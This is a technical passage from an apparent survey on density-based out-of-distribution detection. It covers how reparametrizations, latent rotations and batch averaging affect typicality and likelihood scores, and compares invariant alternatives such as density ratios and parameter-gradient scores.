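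The relation between score and distribution follows from the same argument about small volumes that gives the density of a flow. Let T be a smooth, invertible transformation that preserves a distribution with density p, and let DT(x) be the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. T carries a tiny region of volume V around x to one of volume $\lvert \det DT(x) \rvert \cdot V$ around T(x). Both regions hold the same probability, and the transformed samples still have density p, so

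$$p(T(x)) \cdot \lvert \det DT(x) \rvert \cdot V = p(x) \cdot V$$

Cancelling V and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(T(x)) = \log p(x) - \log \lvert \det DT(x) \rvert$$

The score therefore stays the same only where T preserves volume. It falls where T stretches space and rises where T compresses it.

Suppose waiting times have density $e^{-x}$, so that their log-density is $-x$ and short waits score highest. The transformation $T(x) = -\log(1 - e^{-x})$ swaps short waits with long ones but leaves the distribution of waits unchanged. It turns a wait of 0.1 into a wait of 2.35, which lowers the score from −0.1 to −2.35. This drop of 2.25 equals the logarithm of 9.51, the factor by which $T$ stretches distances at 0.1. Such changes cancel over the whole population, because the transformed waits have the same histogram of scores as the originals.

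A transformation can also change how inputs are distributed while leaving every score the same. In a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, for example, it could keep each point's distance from the origin but push its angle towards the horizontal axis. The points would then bunch together around that axis, but a detector that uses only scores would accept them at the same rate as before.

### Rotating the latent vector

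Rotating a standard Gaussian preserves volume, scores and the distribution. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* to explain a problem in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden signals, such as voices at a party, from recordings that mix them. They convert each signal into a standard normal variable, mix the variables with a rotation, and then apply the inverse conversion. The resulting signals are still independent and have the original distributions, but each is a mixture of the true ones.

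The distribution of the recordings alone therefore doesn't determine which signals are the real voices. Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume doesn't solve this, according to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), because some maps preserve both volume and the distribution. Similarly, even if a density-based detector models a distribution perfectly, that distribution doesn't determine what its individual points mean.

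A normalizing flow makes the same construction available for images. A rotation R turns the latent vector f(x), and the inverse flow produces a new image:

$$x' = f^{-1}(R\,f(x))$$

If x is a sample from the model, its latent vector is Gaussian, the rotated vector is Gaussian too, and x' is again a sample from the model. The rotation also leaves the length of the latent vector unchanged, and with it the latent density. But the detector's score includes the volume term, so it shifts by

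$$\log p(x') - \log p(x) = \log \lvert \det J_f(x') \rvert - \log \lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert$$

A single coupling layer in two dimensions shows the shift. Let f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂·e^{x₁}), for which the volume term is x₁. The input (1, 0) has latent vector (1, 0) and a score of −1.84 − 0.5 + 1 = −1.34. A quarter turn takes the latent vector to (0, 1), which is the latent vector of the input (0, 1). The volume term there is 0, so the score falls to −2.34.

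An attacker can sometimes keep the score the same by also changing the length of the latent vector. The input (0, 1) scores −2.34. Rotating its latent vector another quarter turn and shortening it from 1 to 0.414 gives (−0.414, 0), which has the same score. No change in length can exactly correct the first quarter turn, because no input whose latent vector points in the direction (0, 1) scores as high as −1.34.

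Every rotation preserves the full score exactly in a flow whose volume term is the same for every input, such as the constant-volume Glow from the 2018 experiments on house numbers. In other flows, a rotation can change the score without causing a detector to flag the input. Rotated samples are still samples from the model, so a test that flags 1% of the model's samples also flags 1% of the rotated ones.

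Latent rotations are less useful for an OOD image than this suggests. Suppose the latent vector of a house number has a typical length and the attacker rotates it at random. The result is equally likely to point in any direction, like a Gaussian sample of that length. The inverse flow therefore produces the kind of image the model usually generates, and the house number is lost. A small rotation keeps the picture recognisable because the inverse flow is continuous, but a large one is useful only if the attacker finds a direction that leaves the number legible.

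### Strange vectors with an average score

Samples of the 768-dimensional Gaussian lie close to a thin shell, but that shell also contains vectors that look nothing like samples. If every coordinate equals 1, the squared length is 768, so the log-density is exactly the average for samples, −1,089.7. A vector with √768 ≈ 27.7 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere has the same squared length and so the same log-density. The typicality statistic is zero for both vectors, which is its most typical value.

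The probability that a given coordinate of a Gaussian sample is at least 27.7 standard deviations from zero, in either direction, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹. The probability that any of the 768 coordinates is that large is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁶. The all-ones vector is equally extreme in the mean of its coordinates, which is 1. The mean of a sample's coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.036, so a mean of 1 is also 27.7 standard deviations from zero. A mean that extreme is as improbable as a given coordinate that large because a rotation turns one vector into the other.

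However, every sample is about 27.7 standard deviations from the origin along its own direction, so anyone who picks the direction after seeing the sample can make it look impossible. The two vectors count as strange because someone could describe their patterns beforehand (one huge value, or all values equal). A detector's designer has to choose such patterns before the input arrives, and the Gaussian density does not indicate which ones to choose. Vectors with conspicuous patterns also make up a negligible part of the shell, since a random point on it looks like an ordinary sample. Random errors will practically never produce them, but structured data or an attacker might.

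Bodin and colleagues ran a version of the all-ones test on two large image generators, a diffusion model and a flow-matching model. Both models generated realistic images from a random Gaussian vector and from the same vector rescaled to the most likely length. A constant vector of that length produced a failed image in both models, although the vector's latent density was typical of real samples. This shows that a typical latent density isn't enough for a realistic image. Some detectors might still catch the failed image, because a flow-based score also includes the volume term, which might be unusual for such an image.

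Ordinary photographs can also have unusual latent vectors. Bodin and colleagues ran the diffusion model backwards on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tested whether the coordinates of each resulting vector followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Many failed, even though the model could accurately reconstruct the photographs from them. Numerical error in running the model backwards may explain some of the irregularity, but a detector that required perfectly Gaussian coordinates would still risk flagging many legitimate photographs.

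### What the length of a latent vector leaves out

One version of the typicality test uses only the latent vector $z$ and flags an image if $\lvert \lVert z \rVert - \sqrt{d} \rvert$ is too large. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, argue that this test fails because it reduces a whole vector to its length. Their example is the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has exactly the typical length in five dimensions but a first coordinate they call extremely improbable. A standard normal variable is at least that far from zero about 2.5% of the time, and a five-dimensional sample has a 12% chance of containing at least one such coordinate, so they overstate the case. The example becomes as extreme as they suggest only in high dimensions.

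Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct an OOD distribution that the test can't detect. They draw the first two latent coordinates from a circle of radius √2 and repeat the pair until the vector is full. The average squared coordinate is then always 1, so every vector has exactly the typical length. The repetition doesn't affect the length, though a test that compares coordinates with one another would easily detect it.

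Osada and colleagues also looked for the problem in real images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and applied the latent-length test to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows each pixel to change by up to a fixed amount, while the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small total change that fools the classifier, by a wider margin if the attacker sets a higher confidence. The AUROC of the latent-length test was:

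| Attack | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 8/256 per pixel | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD, up to 2/256 per pixel | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 10 | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 51.1% | 51.9% |

The test did little better than chance on the Carlini–Wagner images, even though the classifier mislabelled every one of them. Neither attack was designed to evade the flow. To find out why the test failed, Osada and colleagues split the 3,072 latent coordinates for CIFAR-10 into the groups of 2,688 and 384 that Glow's architecture creates. On the confidence-0 images, the vector formed by the larger group tended to be longer than usual and the one formed by the smaller group slightly shorter, and these deviations cancelled in the total length.

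Suppose, for instance, that the squared length of the larger group is 100 too high and that of the smaller group is 100 too low, so the total is still 3,072. The first deviation is only 1.4 standard deviations, but the second is 3.6, which is large enough to look suspicious if the test checked the groups separately.

Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. The confidence-0 attack changes images very little, so most latent lengths should stay close to those of the original photographs even without cancellation. However, Osada and colleagues could distinguish the attacked images with another score, the reconstruction error. They map an image to its latent vector and back, then measure the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The inverse is exact in theory, but rounding errors can be large for inputs unlike the training data. On the confidence-0 images, reconstruction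 error had an AUROC of 96.1% for CIFAR-10 and 92.4% for TinyImageNet.

Osada and colleagues' final method combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for atypical latent length. By design, the penalty can't help when the length is typical, and for the confidence-0 images on CIFAR-10 the AUROC was slightly lower with it, at 95.0%. They concede that the method would have difficulty detecting images that resemble natural photographs and also have a typical latent length. They did not test an attack designed to produce such images.

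The latent length and the full log-density have different level sets, so a change that preserves one may alter the other. Nalisnick and colleagues compared tests based on each, using a Glow trained on FashionMNIST. The latent-length test flagged none of the 25-image batches of handwritten digits, while the full log-density test flagged all of them. On small batches of letters, the latent-length test did better, flagging 96% of two-image batches while the full test flagged only 8%. An attacker who has to pass both tests must satisfy two equations instead of one, which still leaves 766 free dimensions in the 768-dimensional case.

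Researchers still use length to check whether latent vectors are Gaussian. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) compares the distribution of the vectors' squared lengths with the distribution a Gaussian would produce. This is stricter than checking the average, since vectors that all had a squared length of exactly 768 would score only about 0.5 out of 1. However, the check ignores direction, so vectors that all pointed the same way would still score close to 1 if their lengths varied as they should. The paper describes a high score as a match in the radial distribution, which is a narrower claim than that the vectors are Gaussian.

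### Batches in which deviations cancel

A single extreme input can go undetected in a batch because deviations can cancel in the average. Suppose a batch of 25 contains one query whose log-density is 480 below average, which a single-input test would flag. If the other 24 queries each score 20 above average, the batch's mean log-density is exactly average. Each of those 24 is one standard deviation above average, so none would look suspicious alone.

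Nalisnick and colleagues compare their typicality test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the entire distribution of scores, not just the mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a batch whose very high and very low scores cancel out in the mean, but it needs enough inputs to estimate a distribution. In their experiments, it never flagged a batch of two images on any dataset. With batches of 25, it flagged 89% of CIFAR-10 batches under a Glow model trained on ImageNet, while the typicality test flagged 74%.

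Larger batches don't help if an unrelated source has the right average score. The condition for this is a single equation. In the notation of the entropy argument, with Q as the unrelated source and $p_\theta$ as the model, the test has nothing to detect if

$$H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) = H(p_\theta)$$

A source passes the test when the effects of its entropy and its divergence on the average score cancel. The Gaussian data from the same argument, with a standard deviation of 0.5, score 288 too high on average in 768 dimensions. Adding 0.866 to every coordinate lowers the average log-density by 288. The squared coordinates then average 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as they do for genuine samples, so the expected batch mean is the same as for genuine samples, however many inputs the test examines.

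The shifted data would pass a single-input typicality test more often than genuine samples because their log-densities vary less, with a standard deviation of about 13 compared with 19.6. A test that flags one genuine sample in 100 would flag only about one shifted sample in 10,000. Adding a constant therefore preserves typicality for this source, although it changes every score and moves the data further from the true mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could detect the narrower spread in a large enough batch, but an attacker could add variation to the scores to match the genuine spread.

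Unaltered images from another dataset can also meet the condition. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images received almost the same distribution of scores as the faces. Their average score was even closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold on the distance from the training average could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images while accepting the faces. Similarly, when an autoregressive model was trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test each flagged only about 1% of 25-image batches of letters. Two methods that also used information from the images themselves flagged at least 99%.

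### When accepting a transformed input is correct

A detector can be correct to accept transformed inputs. If mirrored photographs of animals are as common as the originals, mirroring preserves the distribution, and a mirrored photograph of a horse is as in-distribution as any other photograph of a horse. Similarly, when a latent rotation turns a model's samples into other samples of the model, the rotated samples are still in-distribution as a population. The existence of such transformations therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector misses out-of-distribution inputs.

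A change can leave an input's score the same and still alter its meaning in a harmful way. Suppose an attacker swaps one patient's test results with equally plausible results from another. The collection of records stays the same and every record is genuine, but the doctor now has the wrong information about each patient. A density-based detector can't detect the swap because it measures how plausible a record is, not whose it is. Preventing the swap requires another safeguard, such as a secure link between each record and its patient.

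A transformation evades an OOD detector when it gives an input from outside the distribution an ordinary score. The equation for distribution-preserving transformations applies to these inputs too, wherever the model's density is positive. An image whose log-density is 288 above average gets exactly the average score if the transformation expands the volume around it by a factor of $e^{288}$, which is only 1.45 per coordinate over 768 dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh use transformations of this general kind to swap a chosen inlier with a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution.

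## Does the verdict depend on how the data are represented?

Le Lan and Dinh mostly study changes to the coordinates in which an input is recorded, rather than changes to the input itself. For example, software can convert a photograph from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, and back, with essentially no loss of information. They prove that a change of coordinates can turn an accepted input into a flagged one, even if the detector uses the true density in both coordinate systems.

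### A principle for perfect detectors

Le Lan and Dinh start with classification. A camera turns an object into an array of numbers, but a label such as "horse" applies to the object itself, so a perfect classifier should give the same label whichever coordinates the array uses. For instance, the rule "outside the circle of radius 1" is x₁² + x₂² > 1 in Cartesian coordinates and r > 1 in polar coordinates, and both versions classify every point the same way.

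They argue that being an anomaly is also a property of the object. Their principle is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's verdict should stay the same under any continuous invertible reparametrization. The unlimited-data condition matters because a convenient representation can make learning easier when data are scarce, which they accept.

Density scores break the principle. If f is the change of coordinates and $J_f(x)$ its matrix of partial derivatives, the density in the new coordinates is

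$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert}$$

Rescaling all pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 shifts every log-density by the same amount, because the Jacobian determinant is the same for every input. A recalibrated threshold therefore gives the same verdicts as before. The ranking of inputs can change only if the determinant varies from one input to another.

Writing the 768-dimensional Gaussian in polar coordinates, as a distance r from the origin and 767 angles, changes the verdict. The density gains a factor of $r^{767}$ and a factor that depends on the angles. Along any fixed direction, the density is now zero at the centre and highest at r ≈ 27.7, where the samples are. The one-sided rule therefore flags the centre, which it accepts in Cartesian coordinates.

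### Making every point equally dense

In one dimension, a change of coordinates can remove all differences in density. Under a standard normal distribution, the point 0 has density 0.399 and the point 3 has density 0.0044, so 0 is 90 times as dense. Replacing each x with u = CDF(x), the probability that a sample falls below x, moves 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 0.99865. This change divides the density at each point by the derivative of the CDF, which is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere.

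Every log-density is 0, so a one-sided rule cannot rank inputs. The entropy is also 0, so the two-sided test's statistic is 0 for every input and every batch.

The same trick works in higher dimensions if the density is positive throughout a convex region. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement replaces x₁ by its CDF, x₂ by its CDF given x₁, x₃ by its CDF given x₁ and x₂, and so on. The i-th new coordinate depends only on x₁ through xᵢ, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular. Its diagonal entries are the conditional densities, so its determinant is their product, p(x). The new density is p(x) divided by this determinant, so it again equals 1, and the data fill a hypercube evenly.

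Someone could still flag 0.99865 because it lies close to the edge of the interval. That rule uses position rather than density, and it requires deciding beforehand that edges are suspicious.

### Imposing a score through one coordinate

Proposition 1 of Le Lan and Dinh goes further and shows that one can choose the density of every point. If p is positive on a convex region and s is any continuous function that stays above some positive constant, then there is a continuous invertible map under which the image of each point x has density s(x).

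The map leaves the first D − 1 coordinates alone and replaces the last one by

$$f_D(x) = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The integral is finite because s is at least c, so the integrand is at most p/c. The integrand is also positive, so the new coordinate always increases with the old one and the map is invertible. Its matrix of derivatives is triangular, with ones on the diagonal except for the last entry, which is p(x)/s(x). The determinant is therefore p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it gives s(x).

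The function s does not have to integrate to 1 over the original space, because the map changes volumes as well as densities. A small volume dx becomes (p/s)dx, and the density there is s, so it still holds probability p dx.

To mislead a detector, Le Lan and Dinh pick a region A of ordinary points that holds less than half of the probability. They set s to 0.1 inside A and 1 outside, with a smoothed edge to keep s continuous. For the standard normal distribution, A could be the interval within 0.063 of zero, which holds 5% of samples. A one-sided rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag exactly these central points and accept a point at 3, or even 10. The two-sided test would give the same result, because the new entropy is 0.05 × 2.303 ≈ 0.115, which makes the test statistic 0.115 outside A and 2.19 inside.

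### Swapping an inlier and an outlier

Requiring the transformed data to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. Proposition 2 shows that in two or more dimensions, for any positive density on a convex region and any two points inside it, some continuous invertible map exchanges the densities of the two points while preserving the whole distribution.

Suppose the distribution is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the inlier is (0, 0) and the outlier is (3, 0). The construction has four steps:

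1. Uniformize the data. The Gaussian becomes a uniform distribution on a square, with the inlier at (0.5, 0.5) and the outlier at (0.99865, 0.5).
2. Stretch the square at right angles to the line between the points. This guarantees room for a disc that is centred on their midpoint and contains both, even if the points lie near the top or bottom edge. In this example the disc would fit without stretching, but the general construction stretches the square anyway, about 250-fold if the disc extends 0.001 beyond each point.
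3. Twist the disc. Points at the same distance from the midpoint as the inlier and outlier turn by 180 degrees, so the two change places. The angle shrinks to zero at the rim, which keeps the map continuous. Each ring only rotates, so the twist preserves area and the data stay uniform.
4. Undo the stretch and the uniformization, which restores the Gaussian.

In the original square, the disc is an ellipse about 0.5 long and 0.002 high. It covers less than 0.08% of the area, so the map leaves more than 99.9% of samples unmoved. Population-wide histograms, averages and scores stay the same. But the outlier is now at the densest point of the Gaussian, and the point that was at the centre has a density of 0.0018 instead of 0.159. Knowing the true density and mapping the data to a familiar distribution therefore doesn't determine which individual points are ordinary.

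### Could an attacker use these maps?

Proposition 2 also describes a possible attack on a fixed detector. An attacker could apply the map to incoming inputs, and the outlier would get the inlier's score. Because the map preserves the distribution, the model would still be correct for the transformed data.

It gets that score because the map has turned the outlier into the inlier. If the outlier was a picture of a house number and the inlier a picture of a horse, the detector receives a picture of a horse and correctly accepts it. The house number can be recovered only if a program after the detector reverses the map. An attacker who controls software on both sides of the detector could arrange this, but could also do without Proposition 2 and use a private code in which that horse picture stands for that house number.

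Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use the construction behind Proposition 1 to manipulate a detector's results arbitrarily, without modifying the learned model. In the example with the central region A, however, transforming the inputs alone does not make 3 rank above 0. The map sends 0 to 0 and 3 to about 0.724, and a detector that still uses the standard normal density gives these values 0.399 and 0.307. The intended densities of 0.1 and 1 appear only if somebody retrains the model in the new coordinates or adds the determinant to the scoring formula. An attacker who can edit the scoring formula could more easily make it return any score they like.

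The threat is more realistic if an insider or a supplier chooses the data format before anyone trains the model. To apply Proposition 1, this person would need a good estimate of the data's density and would have to compute an integral for every input. With a copy of a flow, that means evaluating the density at many values of the last coordinate. Lowering a log-density by 288 through a single coordinate means stretching that coordinate locally by a factor of $e^{288}$, or about 10^125. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't exceed about 10^38, and 64-bit numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. Spreading the change over all 768 coordinates avoids these numerical problems but is more complicated than changing only one.

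Proposition 2 requires a uniformizing map, which an attacker can get from a flow by computing the latent vector and applying the normal CDF to each coordinate. The stretch, the twist and mapping back to the input space then take little computation. However, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the CDF to exactly 1 beyond about 8.3 standard deviations, so the method cannot recover the positions of the most extreme outliers.

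Le Lan and Dinh say that, to their knowledge, people rarely design or tamper with input features to confuse density-based methods. Someone who only wants to get one altered image past a fixed detector needs a version of that image that still serves its purpose and has an ordinary score, not a map of the whole space. Neither proposition helps them find such a version.

### Ordinary formats also affect the verdict

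Nobody has to tamper with the coordinates for the choice to matter. Le Lan and Dinh give an example in plain pixel values, with a perfectly known density. They draw 15,625 pixels from a mixture of three colours, each spread evenly over a cube of red, green and blue values:

| Colour | Range per channel | Volume | Share of pixels | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 0 to 10 | 1,000 | 99.89% | 0.0010 |
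| White | 255 to 256 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.0010 |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

A sample contains about 16 white pixels and one or two dark grey ones. A person can easily see the white pixels against the black, but the grey ones are hard to see. White has the same density as near-black, however, because its small share of the probability is concentrated in a small volume. Both the one-sided rule and the single-input typicality test therefore treat only the dark grey pixels as outliers.

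These figures assume that white makes up 1/1001 of the pixels that are not grey. The version published in *Entropy* prints this weight as 1001⁻³, which must be an error, because the paper gives the resulting density as about 10⁻³ and 1001⁻³ is about 10⁻⁹. With the printed weight, white would be the least dense colour, and a picture of this size would almost never contain a white pixel.

Dark grey is ten times rarer than white, so the example is not a clear failure of the detector. But the verdict depends on the volume each colour occupies, which the data format determines. If a camera recorded bright colours more finely, so that the white range was 2.2 units wide in each channel instead of 1, the density of white would fall by a factor of 10.6, to below that of dark grey.

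In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the log-density of the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images drops under a routine conversion from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness. The drop ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. For a given image, it depends only on the Jacobian determinant of the conversion, so it is the same for any model.

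Recalibration would remove a shift common to all images, but these drops differ by up to 1.58. In the 2018 Glow experiment, the average scores of CIFAR-10 and house numbers differed by only about 1.1. The conversion can therefore change the verdict on individual images. Dauncey and colleagues did not convert the house numbers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the conversion would weaken or strengthen the reversal between the two datasets.

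### Is the principle too strong?

An essay from appliedAI TransferLab accepts the mathematics but rejects the principle. It reports that reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, turned down an earlier version of the paper mainly for the same reason.

The essay illustrates the problem with a story about physicists who study particles whose state is a number between 0 and 1. All states are equally common except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high, and the physicists want to find that interval. But their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that had a lower state.

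This fraction is the CDF, so the recorded data are uniform wherever the sparse interval lies, and no amount of recorded data can reveal its location. A simple histogram of direct measurements of the state would find it. But a method that obeys the principle must give equivalent answers for both kinds of measurement, so it must also fail on the direct ones. The essay shows that with n intervals, for at least one position of the sparse interval, at most 2/n of the region such a method flags can lie inside it. With 100 intervals, that is 2%.

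In general, an invariant method that learns only from ordinary data must flag the same region of the uniform hypercube for every distribution. In one dimension, it must flag a fixed set of percentiles, chosen before anyone sees the data.

Proposition 2 leads to a stronger conclusion in two or more dimensions, where a detector that uses only the distribution of ordinary data can satisfy the principle only by flagging everything or nothing. For any two interior points, the proposition gives a map that swaps them and preserves the distribution. The detector receives the same data before and after the swap, so it must flag the same region. But the principle also requires the flags to move with the points, so the detector must flag both points or neither.

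Le Lan and Dinh could accept this conclusion, because they also argue that detection needs explicit prior knowledge. The essay agrees with them that the definition of the problem should not depend on coordinates. The remaining dispute is whether a practical method has to be invariant, and the essay makes a good case that it doesn't. A method may use distances between measurements if those distances mean something in the application.

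The essay also lists conditions under which density scoring is reasonable in a given representation. Anomalies should be rare, overlap little with ordinary data, and not be concentrated in a small region. Simple images can violate the last condition severely. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that all the handwritten digits of MNIST fit in a region of pixel space with volume below 10⁻¹¹⁶. A model that puts only one part in 10¹⁶ of its probability there still gives the region an average density above 10¹⁰⁰. An attacker who chooses the anomalies also has no reason to spread them out.

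### Inputs that the true distribution never produces

Both propositions assume that the density is positive everywhere. If house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, as Zhang and colleagues argue in their estimation-error explanation, no reparametrization can make that density positive, because zero divided by any determinant is still zero. A perfect density model would then flag house numbers in every coordinate system.

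Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. They also doubt that intuition about high-dimensional images can show that two datasets never overlap. They note that deep density models spread some probability over the whole space anyway.

The argument from noise is correct, and Proposition 1 applies, but the map it requires can be far more extreme than any colour conversion or camera setting. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a house number lies at a distance of 10 from the nearest CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The house number's log-density is at least 500,000 below the noise peak at a clean image. To make up this difference, a map would have to compress each of the 3,072 coordinates by a factor of about $e^{163}$. Existing detectors can't rely on such tiny densities, because their models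 give house numbers ordinary or high ones.

### Typicality needs a choice as well

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the two-sided test is as arbitrary as the one-sided rule. The test treats the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian as atypical because samples have a length close to √d. But the average of a sample's coordinates is also nearly constant, at about 0, and the origin is typical by that measure.

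They add that a point at distance √d from the origin looks highly atypical when judged by the average of its components. This is true of the all-ones vector but not of most points at that distance, since ordinary samples also lie about that far from the origin. The main argument still holds, because somebody has to decide whether length, average or some other property should count. The information-theoretic definition of the typical set does single out length in this example, but only because it uses the density, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

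Li and colleagues also have a more basic objection to using density. An operator wants to know the probability that an input came from another source, and a model of ordinary data alone doesn't determine it. In their example, ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The detector scores inputs by their density under a normal model with mean μ. The perfect model, with μ = 0, ranks 2 and −2 equally, although −2 is far more likely to be ordinary, and its AUROC is 85.5%. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the data increasingly badly, but its ranking approaches one that treats larger numbers as more suspicious. The AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best that any detector can achieve here.

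The same conflict appeared in trained models. In one experiment, Gaussian clusters were fitted to the internal features of an image classifier. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with an identity matrix worsened the fit to ordinary data but steadily improved OOD detection. In another, RealNVP flows of various sizes were trained on celebrity faces and tested against CIFAR-10. The worst-fitting flows detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit reduced the AUROC. A better density model is therefore not necessarily a better detector, even without an attacker.

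### Ratios cancel the change of coordinates

A density ratio removes the dependence on coordinates by comparing two models. Let p be the density of ordinary data and q that of a background distribution, which represents what other inputs might look like. A reparametrization divides both by the same determinant, so

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f(x))}{q_{\text{new}}(f(x))} = \frac{p(x)/\lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert}{q(x)/\lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

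If the background density q in the one-dimensional example is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the ratio p/q is 0.399/0.133 = 3.0 at the point 0 and 0.0044/0.081 = 0.055 at the point 3. After uniformization, p is 1 at both points, and q is 0.333 at the first and 18.2 at the second. The ratios are unchanged, so the detector can still distinguish the points.

The essay from appliedAI TransferLab derives the same result from Bayes' rule. If a known fraction of inputs comes from a known source of anomalies, the probability that a given input is an anomaly is the same in all coordinates. This also explains why the earlier impossibility argument doesn't apply to a ratio. A map that preserves p will generally change q, so the detector doesn't receive the same information before and after the swap.

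Making the score invariant requires a guess about the anomalies, in the form of a background density q. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop, who introduced density scoring, interpreted it as a ratio with a uniform background, so a ratio only makes explicit a background that was already assumed. But the score can still depend on the coordinates through the choice of q. Dauncey and colleagues point out that a ratio method that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 builds its background by replacing random pixels with values drawn uniformly. What counts as uniform depends on the coordinates.

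### Gradients with respect to the model's parameters

Dauncey and colleagues propose an invariant score that needs no second model. It uses the gradient of log p_θ(x) with respect to the parameters θ, which measures how strongly further training on an input x would change the network. After training, this gradient should be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones.

Its invariance takes one line to prove. If t = T(x) is the same input in new coordinates, then

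$$\log p_\theta^{\text{new}}(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log \lvert \det J_T(x) \rvert$$

The determinant does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to θ. A similar result holds for the lower bound that variational autoencoders use. Training uses the gradient, which is the same in all coordinates. This helps explain why maximum likelihood can train good generators even though likelihood values are poor guides to anomalies.

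The natural measure of the gradient's size uses the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how large the gradients usually are for the model's own samples and how they vary together. For a gradient g, the measure is $g^{\top}F^{-1}g$, which gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are normally small. Storing F for their Glow model, which has about 44 million parameters, would take about 7,700 terabytes.

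The method therefore uses a rough approximation. For each layer of the network, it computes the logarithm of the squared length of the gradient and fits a normal distribution to these values on held-out ordinary data. It treats the layers as independent and gives a new input a high anomaly score if the input's values have a low joint density under these distributions. This last step is again a density test, now in coordinates that the designers chose. The score does not depend on the format of the images, but a different function of the gradient lengths could rank the inputs differently.

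They compared the method with the typicality test on all 20 ordered pairs of five image datasets. The table gives the AUROC for single images on some of these pairs. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and ImageNet32 is a low-resolution version of ImageNet.

| Trained on | Tested against | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
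| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.0% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 55.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 94.6% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 34.7% | 98.6% | 46.6% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.8% | 51.6% | 34.1% | 56.6% |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 28.6% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 35.7% |
| Average of all 20 pairs | | 72.6% | 85.2% | 70.4% | 72.6% |

With Glow, the gradients did better on 17 of the 20 pairs. They are especially useful for models of faces, where CIFAR-10 images had passed the typicality test in earlier experiments. With the diffusion model, each method did better on ten pairs, and the gradients were much worse at detecting house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. The diffusion scores used only one term of the lower bound, because the full bound took about a minute per image. Both methods failed to detect faces as out-of-distribution when the model was trained on ImageNet32, though Dauncey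 and colleagues question whether a model of such varied photographs should reject faces.

Testing in batches of five improved the results for Glow. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient-based method's AUROC on faces rose to 95.3%, while the typicality test's AUROC stayed below chance at 47.4%.

Like a ratio, the gradient uses information beyond the distribution of ordinary data. It depends on how the density would change with the parameters, and therefore on the network's design. For the same reason, the proof covers only one trained model written in two sets of coordinates. A new network trained on converted images may learn something different.

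Invariance also doesn't protect a ratio or gradient score from altered inputs. The proofs hold only when the model and the input change coordinates together. An attacker who changes only the input gives the same detector a different point, where the ratio or gradients may look ordinary.

### Categories and tokens

Text and other discrete data have probabilities instead of densities. Renaming the values doesn't change their probabilities, so the constructions for continuous data don't apply directly. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the choice of categories plays the role that the choice of coordinates plays for continuous data, because it determines which inputs count as the same.

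Li and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common and each breed has an equal share within its species, a given dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and a given cat breed 5%. A model of breeds therefore treats any dog as 100 times more anomalous than any cat, while a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats gives both 50%. The coarser categories are clearly better for detecting other animals, but we cannot infer that purpose from the breed frequencies.

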